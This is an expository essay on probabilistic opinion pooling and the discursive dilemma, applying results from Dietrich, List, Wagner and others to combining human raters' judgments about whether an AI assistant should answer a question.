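# Probabilistic opinion pooling and the discursive dilemma in aggregating values for AI

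## The discursive dilemma and three ways to pool probabilities

Judgment aggregation combines several people's yes/no judgments on linked propositions into one collective set of judgments. Probabilistic opinion pooling does the same with probabilities. Both belong to social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. Courts, scientific panels and company boards regularly face both tasks, as do AI developers who collect many people's verdicts on how an assistant should behave and want to combine them into a single standard.

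Take three raters who are looking at a user's question to an AI assistant and at the assistant's draft answer. They judge three propositions:

- A: the asker can use the answer safely.
- B: the answer is accurate.
- C: the assistant should answer.

All three accept that C holds exactly when A and B both hold. They vote like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
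| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater reasons correctly. Rater 2 thinks the answer is safe but wrong, rater 3 thinks it is right but unsafe, and both conclude that the assistant should not give it. Yet the majority holds that the answer is safe, that it is accurate, and that the assistant should withhold it, which contradicts the principle all three started from. This contradiction is called the discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces a version of it to Poisson in 1837, and the modern discussion to a 1986 article by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. In their example, three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual obligation, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable.

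The dilemma extends beyond majority voting to a large family of rules. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, considered rules that accept any combination of consistent and complete individual judgments, treat all people alike, and make the verdict on each proposition depend only on who accepts it, in the same way for every proposition. They proved that when the issues include two separate propositions and their conjunction, no such rule always returns a collective set of judgments that is complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

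The three raters' votes show why. If all people and all propositions count alike, the rule can depend only on the number of yes votes. If two votes out of three are enough for acceptance, the group accepts A, B and not-C, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, one vote must be, because the group has to take a side on every question. The group then accepts both C (rater 1's vote) and not-A (rater 3's vote), which is also a contradiction.

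Each of List and Pettit's ways out gives up one of the conditions. A group can vote on the premises A and B and derive C from the results, in which case the assistant answers. It can vote on C alone, in which case the assistant stays silent. It can appoint one person to decide. Or it can hope that the raters can be placed in a row so that, for every proposition, the yes votes are all on one side and the no votes all on the other. Majority voting then reproduces the view of the person in the middle, which is consistent. Our three raters can't be ordered this way, because each is alone on one proposition and would have to stand at an end of the row, where there is room for only two of them.

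### From verdicts to probabilities

List and Pettit explicitly set aside degrees of confidence and treat each judgment as yes or no. A rater who has checked every line of the answer and a rater who has a vague good feeling about it therefore each contribute one yes to B. Probabilities preserve this difference in confidence, and a separate literature, parts of which are older than the work on yes/no judgments, studies how to combine them.

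The definitions here follow *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017). The *agenda* is the set of propositions that people judge, and it contains the negation of each of its members. The raters' agenda is A, B, C and their negations. Someone's probabilities on an agenda are *coherent* if they can be extended to a full probability function over all logical combinations of its members. The example has four possible worlds (both A and B hold, only A, only B, neither), and C holds only in the first. A coherent rater who gives 0.7 to both A and B must therefore give C a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. C can't be more probable than either premise, and the probability that at least one premise is false is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A *pooling rule* is a function that takes one coherent set of probabilities from each person and returns one coherent set for the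 group.

Most of the discussion concerns three such rules, which *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews side by side. P₁, …, Pₙ are the probabilities that the n people assign.

Linear pooling is a weighted average. For every proposition X,

P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They also have to be the same for every proposition. This is a real restriction, since a group might like to listen to its safety specialist on A and to somebody else on C. But suppose the specialist gives A a probability of 0.2 while the colleague gives C a probability of 0.6. The group would then consider C three times as probable as A, although C can't hold without A.

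Geometric pooling works on possible worlds. For every world ω,

P(ω) = c · P₁(ω)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

again with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The constant c rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum over the worlds where it holds.

Multiplicative pooling drops the weights and brings in a fixed function P₀, which Dietrich and List call the calibrating function:

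P(ω) = c · P₀(ω) · P₁(ω) · … · Pₙ(ω).

In the simplest case P₀ is uniform and has no effect.

In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew's recent survey, *Opinion Pooling* (2024), three epidemiologists put the probability that polio will be gone by 2030 at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.50 and geometric pooling gives 0.49. Multiplicative pooling with a uniform P₀ gives 0.47. When there are only two worlds, the last two rules are easiest to follow in odds (the probability for divided by the probability against). Geometric pooling takes the geometric average of people's odds, and multiplicative pooling multiplies the odds together.

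Although the numbers are close, Dietrich and List argue that the choice of method depends on what the group wants its probability for. If it is supposed to represent the members fairly, there is a good case for linear pooling, which makes the group's probability for each proposition depend only on the members' probabilities for that proposition. Linear pooling is the only method that meets this condition and also respects unanimous opinions, as the next section explains. The condition also prevents a chair from shifting the group's view on one question by adding others to the agenda. If the goal is instead to make the best use of what the members know, Dietrich and List think linear pooling is the wrong method, even when more competent members get more weight. They recommend geometric pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplicative pooling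 for people who each have private information.

Geometric pooling has problems even before any evidence comes in. If one person gives a world probability zero, the product for that world is zero, whatever probabilities the others give it. If we read the three raters' yes/no verdicts as probabilities of 1 and 0, each rater puts all their probability on a different world, so every world's product is zero and the products can't be rescaled to sum to 1. For this reason, Dietrich and List restrict the rule to people who give every world some positive probability.

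The result also depends on how finely one divides the worlds. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. The pooled probability of "no rain" stays at 0.5 if one pools over rain and no rain, but rises to about 0.515 if one pools over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, even though the forecasters agree on 0.5. A developer who pooled ratings this way would have to decide how many ways of being unsafe to distinguish, and that decision would affect the group's probability that the answer is accurate.

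### Evidence that everyone shares

The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is about learning. Suppose two people give a proposition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the proposition is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds go up by a factor of four.

The evidence multiplies the odds by 4. If the two people update first, the one at 0.8 goes from odds of 4 to 16, a probability of about 0.94, and the one at 0.2 goes from odds of 1/4 to 1, a probability of 0.50. The linear average is then about 0.72. If they average first, they get 0.50, and updating on the same evidence raises it to 0.80. The result of linear pooling here therefore depends on whether they update before or after averaging.

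Geometric pooling gives 0.80 whether the group pools or updates first. If it pools first, the geometric average of odds of 4 and 1/4 is 1, and the evidence raises this to 4. If it updates first, the odds become 16 and 1, and their geometric average is also 4. The order doesn't matter because updating multiplies everyone's probability for a world by the same factor L (up to rescaling). The pooled product is then multiplied by L to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which is just L because the weights add up to 1.

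External Bayesianity is the requirement that a group reach the same result whether it pools its probabilities before or after updating on evidence. Dietrich and List defend it as protection against manipulation, because without it anyone who controls when information is released can use the timing to change the group's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew give a legal example, in which a company's board is liable if its collective probability that a product would injure people was above some level. Under linear pooling, whether a court finds the board liable could depend on whether the court pools or updates first. Fixing the weights in advance does not remove the problem. A 1964 theorem of Madansky's, which Elkin and Pettigrew set out for two people, shows that the two orders agree under linear pooling only if one person has all the weight, the two people agree on how likely the evidence was, or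 they agree on how likely the proposition is once the evidence is in.

Elkin and Pettigrew, however, are not convinced that a group should want external Bayesianity. They describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel is nearly sure that a certain horse won yesterday, and Fang is nearly sure that it lost. The newspaper then reports that it won. Daniel made the better prediction, so it is unclear why the two should carry the same weight after the news as before. A 1968 result of Raiffa's makes this idea precise by showing that linear pooling does commute with updating if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability that person gave to the evidence. In the example above, the person at 0.8 considered the evidence a little over twice as likely as the other person did, so equal weights become 0.68 and 0.32. Pooling the updated probabilities with these weights gives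 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50, or about 0.80.

This reply works well when weights measure reliability, but poorly when they are meant to give everyone an equal say. If a developer recruits raters to represent a public, a rater should not lose influence because a piece of evidence surprised them. The reply therefore supports linear pooling more as a way to track the truth, which Dietrich and List thought it unsuited for, than as a way to represent people fairly, where they thought it strongest.

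### Evidence that only one person has

Suppose two people both give a proposition a probability of 0.9. Any average of the two, linear or geometric, is also 0.9. This is surely the right result if they have read the same report and drawn the same conclusion.

But suppose the two people started from a uniform prior of 0.5 and each reached 0.9 on separate evidence. Each person's evidence then favours the proposition 9 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, together they favour it 81 to 1, which makes the probability about 0.99. Multiplicative pooling gives exactly this result. Dietrich and List use the example of a panel of climate experts who all arrive at 0.9 privately. They conclude that requiring the pooled probability to match a unanimous opinion is a mistake when information is private, because the members together have more information than any one of them.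 For two people who read the same report, however, multiplicative pooling would count that report twice.

The right pooled value depends heavily on the prior, which can't be worked out from the reports alone. If n people share a prior p, Dietrich and List show that P₀ has to be proportional to 1/p^(n−1), which removes the n − 1 extra copies of the prior that multiplication introduces. If the two people had started at 0.9, neither would have learned anything on balance, and the right pooled value would be 0.9. If they had started at 0.1, each would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1 to reach 0.9, and the right pooled value would be above 0.998.

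The earlier pair, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, shows how each of the three rules handles evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, depending on who receives it. Weights are equal and P₀ is uniform.

| | Both update, then pool | Only the first person updates, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Multiplicative | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

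Geometric pooling matches the last column when the evidence is public, multiplicative pooling when it is private. Could some other rule manage both? Dietrich (2016), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, proved that none can, at least for evidence of this sort. Public evidence forces geometric weights that add up to 1, private evidence forces a weight of 1 for each person, and with two or more people those demands conflict. (Both results assume that a group whose members are all completely undecided stays undecided, and the one about public evidence also assumes that small changes in opinion never make the group's view jump.)

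The conflict depends on the sort of evidence involved. Evidence of 4 to 1 shifts the odds without ruling anything out, because the two people have probabilities only for the proposition it bears on, not for the evidence itself. Dietrich shows that the conflict disappears if the evidence is itself a proposition to which everyone gives a probability, and which people then learn for certain. Learning it sets the probability of some worlds to zero and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. A geometric rule with any positive weights passes both effects on to the group, whether one member has learned the fact or all of them have. If the pair at 0.8 and 0.2 had also held probabilities for the evidence, and agreed on how strongly it bears on the proposition, the 0.67 in the table would have been 0.80.

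Baccelli and Stewart (2023) take this further in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, and their result qualifies the view that geometric pooling is for shared information. They consider people who start from a common prior and each privately learn some true fact that rules out worlds. Under certain further assumptions, geometric pooling of the resulting opinions gives the same answer as full Bayesian updating on what everybody has reported. Linear pooling does so only in trivial cases.

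For example, suppose the raters' four worlds start out equally probable. One rater runs a check and learns that the answer is safe; another looks up the sources and learns that it is accurate. Each now gives C a probability of 0.5. Linear pooling leaves C at 0.5, although together the raters have established both things that C requires. Geometric pooling puts C at 1, because it rules out any world to which either rater gives probability zero, leaving only the one where the answer is both safe and accurate. The veto that looked like a defect earlier helps here only because both raters are right about what they have ruled out. A single rater who was wrongly certain would pass the error on to the whole group.

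Real raters will rarely fit either pure case. They typically read the same instructions and draft answer but bring different background knowledge, some of which two or three of them may have learned from the same source. Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is right when part of a group shares evidence that the rest lacks, and that the argument for multiplying fails when private evidence is correlated. One can in principle do better by treating everyone's reports as data and updating on them, but that requires a model of how likely each combination of reports would be in each possible world. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a model or agree on one.

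## The case that probabilities avoid the dilemma

Linear pooling has faults in handling evidence, but it removes the contradiction that the three raters ran into. If each yes is a probability of 1, each no is 0, and the raters have equal weights, the averages are 2/3 for A (the asker can use the answer safely), 2/3 for B (the answer is accurate) and 1/3 for C (the assistant should answer). Given the averages for A and B, the probability of C must lie between 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 and 2/3, so the three averages are coherent. They correspond to a probability of 1/3 for each of three worlds: one where A and B both hold, one where only A holds, and one where only B holds.

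Averaging always keeps the probabilities consistent. Each rater's probabilities satisfy C ≥ A + B − 1, C ≤ A and C ≤ B, and because these inequalities are linear, any weighted average of the raters' probabilities satisfies them too. In the discursive dilemma, majority voting in effect rounds each average separately, A and B up to 1 and C down to 0, which breaks the first inequality.

Averaging works equally well for less extreme opinions. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes three people who all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 to a second claim, that the country needs immigration policies to attract skilled workers, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to both claims together. The averages are 0.7, 0.57 and 0.47. The three also judge the conditional "if the first claim is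 true, so is the second", which fails only when the first is true and the second false. Their average for it is 0.77, which matches the value calculated from the other averages, 1 − 0.7 + 0.47.

### Why the axioms lead to averaging

Many rules avoid contradictions by giving up enough of what makes majority voting attractive. The stronger argument for probabilities is that a group can keep requirements very similar to those that cause problems for yes/no judgments and change only the kind of opinion it combines.

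Eventwise independence, introduced in the case for linear pooling, requires that the group's probability for a proposition depend only on the members' probabilities for it. The formula can differ from one proposition to another. Dietrich and List connect this condition to the democratic idea that people's views on an issue should settle the group's view on that issue. They add the practical advantage that a panel can work through its questions one at a time. Consensus preservation requires that if every member is certain of a proposition, the group is certain of it too.

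János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, showed that only linear pooling satisfies these two axioms when there are at least three possible worlds and the agenda contains every logical combination of its members. Elkin and Pettigrew call this one of the central results in the field. The result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to put little restriction on the choice of formula.

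Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, gives a short proof. Let x be the list of people's probabilities for world 1 and y the list for world 2, with the rest of everyone's probability on world 3. Now let everyone move all their probability from world 1 to world 2. Nobody's probability for world 3 has changed, so the group's hasn't either. Everyone gives world 1 a probability of zero, so the group does too. The group's probability for world 2 must therefore have risen by exactly what world 1 lost:

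f₂(x + y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y),

where f₁ and f₂ are the formulas for the two worlds. Setting y to zero shows that f₁ and f₂ are the same function f, so f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only functions with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy this equation are weighted sums with non-negative weights. The weights add up to 1 because the group has to be certain of whatever everyone is certain of.

This proof needs the full set of logical combinations, whereas the raters' agenda contains A, B and C but not "A or B". Few real panels would want the full set, since two logically unrelated propositions generate 16 combinations and five generate more than four billion. Eventwise independence is also hard to defend for many of these combinations. If a panel wants a probability for "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", it should surely consider what its members think about blizzards and about interest rates.

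Dietrich and List therefore asked which smaller agendas still lead to linear pooling. In Theorem 5+, their most relevant result here, the answer depends on whether the agenda is *non-simple*. An agenda is non-simple if it contains three or more propositions that can't all be true together but could be if any one of them were dropped. (For infinite agendas there is a technical limit on the size of this set.) The raters' agenda is non-simple because it contains A, B and not-C. All three together are contradictory, but rater 1 accepts A and B, rater 2 accepts A and not-C, and rater 3 accepts B and not-C, each without contradiction. Each of the three propositions therefore has two supporters, which is the pattern that produced the dilemma. Non-simple agendas are the ones on which majority voting can produce a contradiction.

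Theorem 5+ covers non-simple agendas with more than four propositions, not counting any that are necessarily true or necessarily false. The raters' agenda has six such propositions. On an agenda the theorem covers, every pooling rule that satisfies eventwise independence and a somewhat stronger consensus axiom is linear, whether the opinions are probabilities or yes/no judgments. On any finite simple agenda, some non-linear rule satisfies the same axioms.

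### How averaging turns into dictatorship

One theorem can cover both yes/no judgments, which produce the dilemma, and probabilities, which don't, because a linear rule that must always return 0 or 1 has to be a dictatorship. Suppose only rater 1 accepts A. The average for A is then w₁, rater 1's weight, so w₁ must be 0 or 1. The same goes for the other two weights. Since the weights add up to 1, one rater has all the weight and the others have none.

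The same problem arises on finite scales with more than two values. Wagner reports a theorem, proved with Shattuck, about people who assign probabilities to three or more worlds on a finite scale, such as whole percentages. If the group must use the same scale, eventwise independence and consensus preservation again allow only dictatorship. For example, if one person gives a world 1% and everyone else gives it 0%, the group's figure is that person's weight times 1%, which is a whole percentage only if the weight is 0 or 1. The problem disappears if the group may use more decimal places than its members do.

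Gordienko and colleagues attribute the escape from dictatorship to individuals being able to submit graded opinions. The example of the three raters suggests that the group being able to give a graded answer matters more. The raters submitted only ones and zeros, and averaging still gave a coherent result because the group could answer 2/3.

### How much depends on the consensus axiom

The stronger axiom in Theorem 5+, conditional consensus compatibility, concerns certainty about one proposition given another. For example, everyone might be certain that a civil war would bring a famine. Roughly, if every member's stated probabilities are consistent with a set of such conditional certainties, the group's probabilities must be consistent with the same set.

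For the raters' agenda, the axiom requires the group to rule out any world that every member rules out. This is because the probabilities of A, B and C fix the probability of every world. For example, the world where only A holds has probability P(A) − P(C), and the world where neither A nor B holds has probability 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(C). Plain consensus preservation is weaker, since it preserves unanimous certainty only about A, B, C and their negations.

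With the plain axiom, the raters could use a yes/no rule that is not a dictatorship by picking a fixed subgroup of two or more and accepting A, B or C only when everyone in the subgroup accepts it. This never produces a contradiction, because the whole subgroup accepts C exactly when it accepts both A and B. Such rules are called oligarchies, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy whose subgroup has one member. Filmus notes in *Classification aggregation* (2026) that oligarchies are the only rules available for two propositions and their conjunction if the group decides proposition by proposition and respects unanimity.

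In the original example, an oligarchy of all three raters rejects A because of rater 3 and B because of rater 2, so it holds that the answer is neither safe nor accurate, even though every rater thinks it is at least one of the two. Any oligarchy with two or more members can produce this result, so the stronger axiom eliminates every oligarchy except dictatorship. Oligarchies also represent a large public poorly, since a single rater in a subgroup of a thousand could stop the group from ever calling an answer safe.

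The plain axiom also allows other rules for probabilities. Dietrich and List prove that non-linear rules exist for agendas like this one. One simple example starts at 1 and subtracts each rater's doubt (1 minus their probability), stopping at 0. Three raters who each give A a probability of 0.9 produce a group probability of 0.7. The results for A, B and C are always coherent, and if the raters submit only ones and zeros, the rule becomes the oligarchy of all three.

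| Consensus axiom, with eventwise independence | Yes/no rules for A, B and C | Probability rules for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain consensus preservation | Oligarchies, including dictatorships | Linear pooling and some non-linear rules |
| Conditional consensus compatibility | Dictatorships only | Linear pooling only |

Linear pooling satisfies both axioms, so probabilities avoid the dilemma under either one. The stronger axiom is needed to show that linear pooling is the *only* method that works for probabilities, and that only a dictatorship works for yes/no judgments. Dietrich and List consider their strengthened axioms less compelling than the plain one, though defensible in some cases.

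The strongest axiom has consequences that many people would reject. Suppose three people vote on three logically unrelated propositions, and each accepts a different two and rejects the third. The majority accepts all three, which is consistent, but every voter is certain that at least one of them is false. The axiom forbids this outcome, and with eventwise independence it forces dictatorship even where majority voting could never produce a contradiction. That is a good reason to rest the argument on Theorem 5+, which applies only where the logical connections between propositions cause the impossibility.

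### Pooling the premises first

Eventwise independence is easier to accept for A and B than for C. Raters judge whether the assistant should answer by thinking about safety and accuracy, so it seems strange to pool their opinions on C while ignoring their opinions on A and B. For such cases, Dietrich and List (2017) propose premise-based pooling in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*. The group pools probabilities for the basic propositions, and the results constrain the probabilities of the others. For example, the group could find the probability of "rain and heat" by pooling the probabilities of rain and of heat, then combining them with an estimate of their correlation, perhaps taken from the members' own opinions.

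The formal axiom is eventwise independence restricted to the premises. One argument for it is that once people's beliefs about a premise are known, their beliefs about other propositions add nothing relevant, because they either follow from their beliefs about the premise or are unrelated to them. Another is that a group, as a rational agent, should reason from premises to conclusions as a person would.

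Dietrich and List also see reason to restrict the consensus axiom, because unanimity about a conclusion can be spurious. Raters 2 and 3 both reject C, but for opposite reasons. A panel of only such raters would agree that the assistant should stay silent but disagree about every reason for it.

Their linearity result carries over to the premises. If the premises form a non-simple agenda, and the group preserves any unanimous certainty about one premise given another, then the group's probability for each premise is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. Their example has three premises about the climate: carbon dioxide is above some threshold, carbon dioxide above that threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free, and Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two together contradict the negation of the third. Dietrich and Philippe Mongin showed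 in 2010 that analogous conditions for yes/no judgments lead to dictatorship.

The raters' premises, A and B, have no logical connection, so the theorem does not force the group to average, only to use the same formula for both. Yes/no judgments don't force a dictator either, because majority votes on A and B can't contradict each other. The contrast between averaging and dictatorship appears only when the premises can be jointly inconsistent.

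A more basic objection is that no formal test determines which propositions are the premises. Let E be the proposition that the answer is either both safe and accurate or neither. B holds exactly when A and E are both true or both false, so the group could treat A and E as basic and derive B. Rater 1 accepts E, and the other two reject it. The assistant answers if the group takes majority votes on A and B, but stays silent if the group votes on A and E instead, because the group then concludes that the answer is safe but inaccurate.

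Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the group assigns probability 2/3 to each of A and B, the probability of C can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. If it assigns 2/3 to A and 1/3 to E, the probability of C can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3.

Dietrich and List accept that choosing premises takes interpretation and that people may disagree about it. They suggest that a proposition might count as basic if a natural language can express it without joining simpler sentences with words like "and" and "or". This would exclude E, but what counts as basic would then depend on the language. As a fallback, they call a proposition a premise whenever the group wants its collective probability to depend only on the members' probabilities for it. The axiom is then true by definition, but it doesn't help a group decide which propositions are premises.

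### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

The argument also applies to rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Such a rule must be a dictatorship if it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and if its ranking of each pair depends only on how people rank that pair.

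Suppose three raters rank three draft answers. Rater 1 ranks them x, y, z; rater 2 ranks them y, z, x; and rater 3 ranks them z, x, y. Two raters put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Averaging gives each of these three comparisons a probability of 2/3. Any single ranking makes at most two of them true, so coherent probabilities for the three can add up to at most 2, and these add up to exactly 2. They are coherent because they follow from giving each rater's ranking a probability of 1/3.

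The three comparisons are inconsistent together, although any two are consistent, so the agenda is non-simple. Dietrich and List conclude that with more than two options, eventwise independence and conditional consensus compatibility again allow only linear pooling. Their axioms are at least as demanding as Arrow's, but they allow a family of averages, whereas Arrow's allow only a dictatorship. They add that this escape may be practical only in special contexts, because of what a probability of 2/3 for "x above y" could mean.

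On the first of two readings, the number is a degree of belief that x is the better answer. This reading makes sense only if there is a correct ranking to have beliefs about, which is plausible for the accuracy of three drafts but much less so for their tone.

On the second reading, the number measures how strongly someone prefers x to y, and there doesn't have to be a correct ranking. But these vague preferences must still be coherent, meaning they could come from a probability distribution over definite rankings. Someone who prefers x to y to degree 0.8, and y to z to degree 0.8, must prefer x to z to at least degree 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The theorem doesn't cover someone who has those two preferences but feels torn between x and z and gives that comparison 0.5. Most work on vague preferences doesn't impose this requirement, and Dietrich and List point out that this work has tended to produce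 impossibility results like Arrow's.

Averaging has some separate support where people disagree about values. In Keith Lehrer and Wagner's model, people move towards a consensus by averaging one another's opinions, weighted by how much they respect each other. Martini and colleagues argue that this works poorly for factual disputes but much better for disagreements about preferences and about ethical or aesthetic values. However, their argument is about whether people who respect each other may reasonably compromise, and it doesn't settle whether anyone's values are as coherent as the second reading requires.

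## The case that the dilemma returns

Graded opinions don't prevent the discursive dilemma unless the group also combines them in the right way, and many panels use the median instead of the average. Suppose three raters each think that safety and accuracy have nothing to do with each other. Each rater's probability for C (the assistant should answer) is then the product of their probabilities for A (the asker can use the answer safely) and B (the answer is accurate):

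| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Rater 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Rater 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

If A and B both have a probability of 0.9, C can't be below 0.8, so the medians are incoherent. The means are coherent because the mean for C lies between about 0.27 and 0.63, the range that the means for A and B allow.

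These raters hold milder versions of the opinions that produced the original contradiction, and taking the median of their opinions produces a milder version of it. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits 2025) treats yes/no judgments as a special case of numerical ones. When an odd number of people submit only ones and zeros, the median is the majority verdict. The median is also calculated separately for each proposition and preserves unanimous certainty. On an agenda with every logical combination of its members, only linear pooling can do both and stay coherent, so the median must be incoherent for some sets of opinions.

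### Why panels use medians anyway

A median protects a panel's score from one unusually strict or lenient member, and *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this reason. In this benchmark, a language model acts as a lawyer, interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo. Three other language models score the result against checklists, and the panel's score is the median of the three. If one judge comes from the same company as the lawyer model, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores.

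Zhang and colleagues compared medians with means across 168,383 scores from full panels. Using means would have moved the scores by 0.035 to 0.066 on average, depending on what the panel was scoring. The largest changes were in the scores for whether the lawyer asked the questions, and whether the memo covered the legal points, that experts had specified. More than half of the scores on each of these would have moved by over 0.05.

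They defend the median as the counterpart of majority voting for continuous scores. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the mean is 0.67, which matches no judge's verdict. But the raters' averages stayed coherent because they could take such in-between values. A panel that uses the median instead loses little when the items on its checklist are logically separate, but it may contradict itself when one item follows from others.

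Medians also discourage exaggeration. If rater 1 reports 1 for C instead of 0.81, the mean rises from 0.33 to about 0.39, while the median stays at 0.09. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) examines this problem for experts who report probability distributions over a numerical quantity. It requires, roughly, that no expert can gain by misreporting the probability that the quantity is below a given level. Even though the experts report probabilities, only dictatorships satisfy both this requirement and eventwise independence, because eventwise independence leads to weighted averages, and experts can manipulate any weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them.

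The best reply is that strategic reporting matters more when raters have a stake in the result. Paid raters and language-model judges usually have none, so a developer can average their scores without losing coherence. The conflict is harder to avoid when the raters are members of the public who care how the assistant behaves.

A panel could also keep the medians for A and B and derive C from them. That would put C between 0.8 and 0.9, although two of the three raters put it at 0.09.

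### When pooling the premises gives a different answer

Averaging doesn't remove this conflict between premises and conclusions. Take raters 2 and 3 alone, with equal weights. Both treat A and B as probabilistically independent, meaning that the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. (This is a different idea from eventwise independence, which concerns the pooling rule.) The group can combine their opinions in several ways:

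| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Pool A and B, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Linear pooling keeps the value that both raters gave C, but it doesn't preserve their shared view that A and B are independent. The group gives B a probability of 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 if A holds, and 0.82 if it doesn't. It would therefore treat learning that an answer is safe as strong evidence that the answer is inaccurate.

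Some algebra shows how general this is. If two people hold A and B independent, with probabilities a₁ and b₁ for one and a₂ and b₂ for the other, the linear average for "A and B" differs from the product of the averages by

w₁w₂(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.16, the gap between 0.25 and 0.09. Linear pooling preserves the independence only if the two people agree on A, they agree on B, or one person gets all the weight.

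Geometric pooling succeeds here because there are only four possible worlds. Both raters give 0.09 to the world where A and B both hold and 0.09 to the world where neither does. One rater gives the remaining two worlds 0.81 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01 and 0.81. The geometric average is 0.09 for every world, so each gets 0.25 after rescaling.

This can fail when there is a fifth world. Suppose the raters also consider whether the user will complain if the answer is neither safe nor accurate. Rater 2 splits the 0.09 for that case into 0.08 for a complaint and 0.01 for none, and rater 3 does the reverse. Both still treat A and B as independent. But geometric pooling now gives A and B about 0.55 each and C about 0.28, and independence would require about 0.30 for C.

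Dietrich and List report that no linear, geometric or multiplicative rule preserves probabilistic independence in general unless it is dictatorial. The same is true of a large class of other rules. The result requires at least five possible worlds; with four or fewer, some non-dictatorial rules preserve independence. According to a theorem in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), only dictatorship satisfies eventwise independence and also preserves probabilistic independence. Dictatorship satisfies ten of the axioms considered in the paper, which presents this as a warning that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful.

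### Which kinds of independence are worth keeping

Dietrich and List reply that a group has no reason to preserve every case of independence. When someone rolls a fair die, "the number is even" and "the number is at most 2" are independent, since their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3 and the probability of both is 1/6. This independence is a coincidence of the numbers, and a slight bias in the die would usually remove it. Dietrich and List think it more plausible to preserve only independence that reflects how events are causally connected.

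This reply greatly weakens the general requirement, but it doesn't settle the raters' case, because they may well have a causal reason to treat A and B as independent. For example, what makes an answer dangerous may have nothing to do with what makes it wrong. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) suggests that such cases can be difficult. It sets aside contrived combinations of events and traces the impossibility among the basic ones entirely to pairs that are independent by themselves but become related, in someone's opinion, once other events are known. Safety and accuracy can be such a pair. If a user complains about an answer, learning that it was safe makes it more likely that it was inaccurate. Two separate causes of the same effect typically follow this pattern, and their independence is causal rather than accidental.

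Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, proposes that a group start from the opinions its members actually hold and choose a pooled distribution that preserves the independence they consider significant, rather than look for one formula that works for every possible set of opinions. The raters could agree that A and B are unrelated, average their probabilities for each, and multiply the averages. But this raises the probability of C to 0.25, when both raters gave it 0.09.

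The correlation that linear pooling introduces also has some merit. Suppose the group is unsure which rater to trust and then learns that A is true. Rater 2 gave A a probability of 0.9 and rater 3 gave it 0.1, so the group should now trust rater 2 nine times as much as rater 3. Rater 2 gave B a probability of 0.1 and rater 3 gave it 0.9, so reweighting gives B a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, the figure that looked strange above. The correlation therefore makes sense if the weights express how likely each rater is to be right, but much less sense if they give each rater an equal say.

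### The same problem with quantities

The averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.09 are at least coherent, because the probabilities of A and B don't determine the probability of C. But many groups estimate quantities for which the premises do determine the conclusion. Claussen and Røisland (2007), in *A quantitative discursive dilemma*, study groups that estimate a variable y that is a function D of several others. They show that, under rules that handle each variable separately and treat all variables alike, the form of D determines whether the group's estimates can satisfy it.

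Averaging estimates can produce inconsistent results when one quantity is the product of two others. Suppose one rater expects a bad answer to mislead nine users and waste one hour of each user's time, while another expects it to mislead one user and waste nine hours. Both put the total harm at nine hours. The averages are five users and five hours per user, which imply a total of 25 hours. If the group adopts these averages, it must either reject the total both raters agree on or report three inconsistent numbers.

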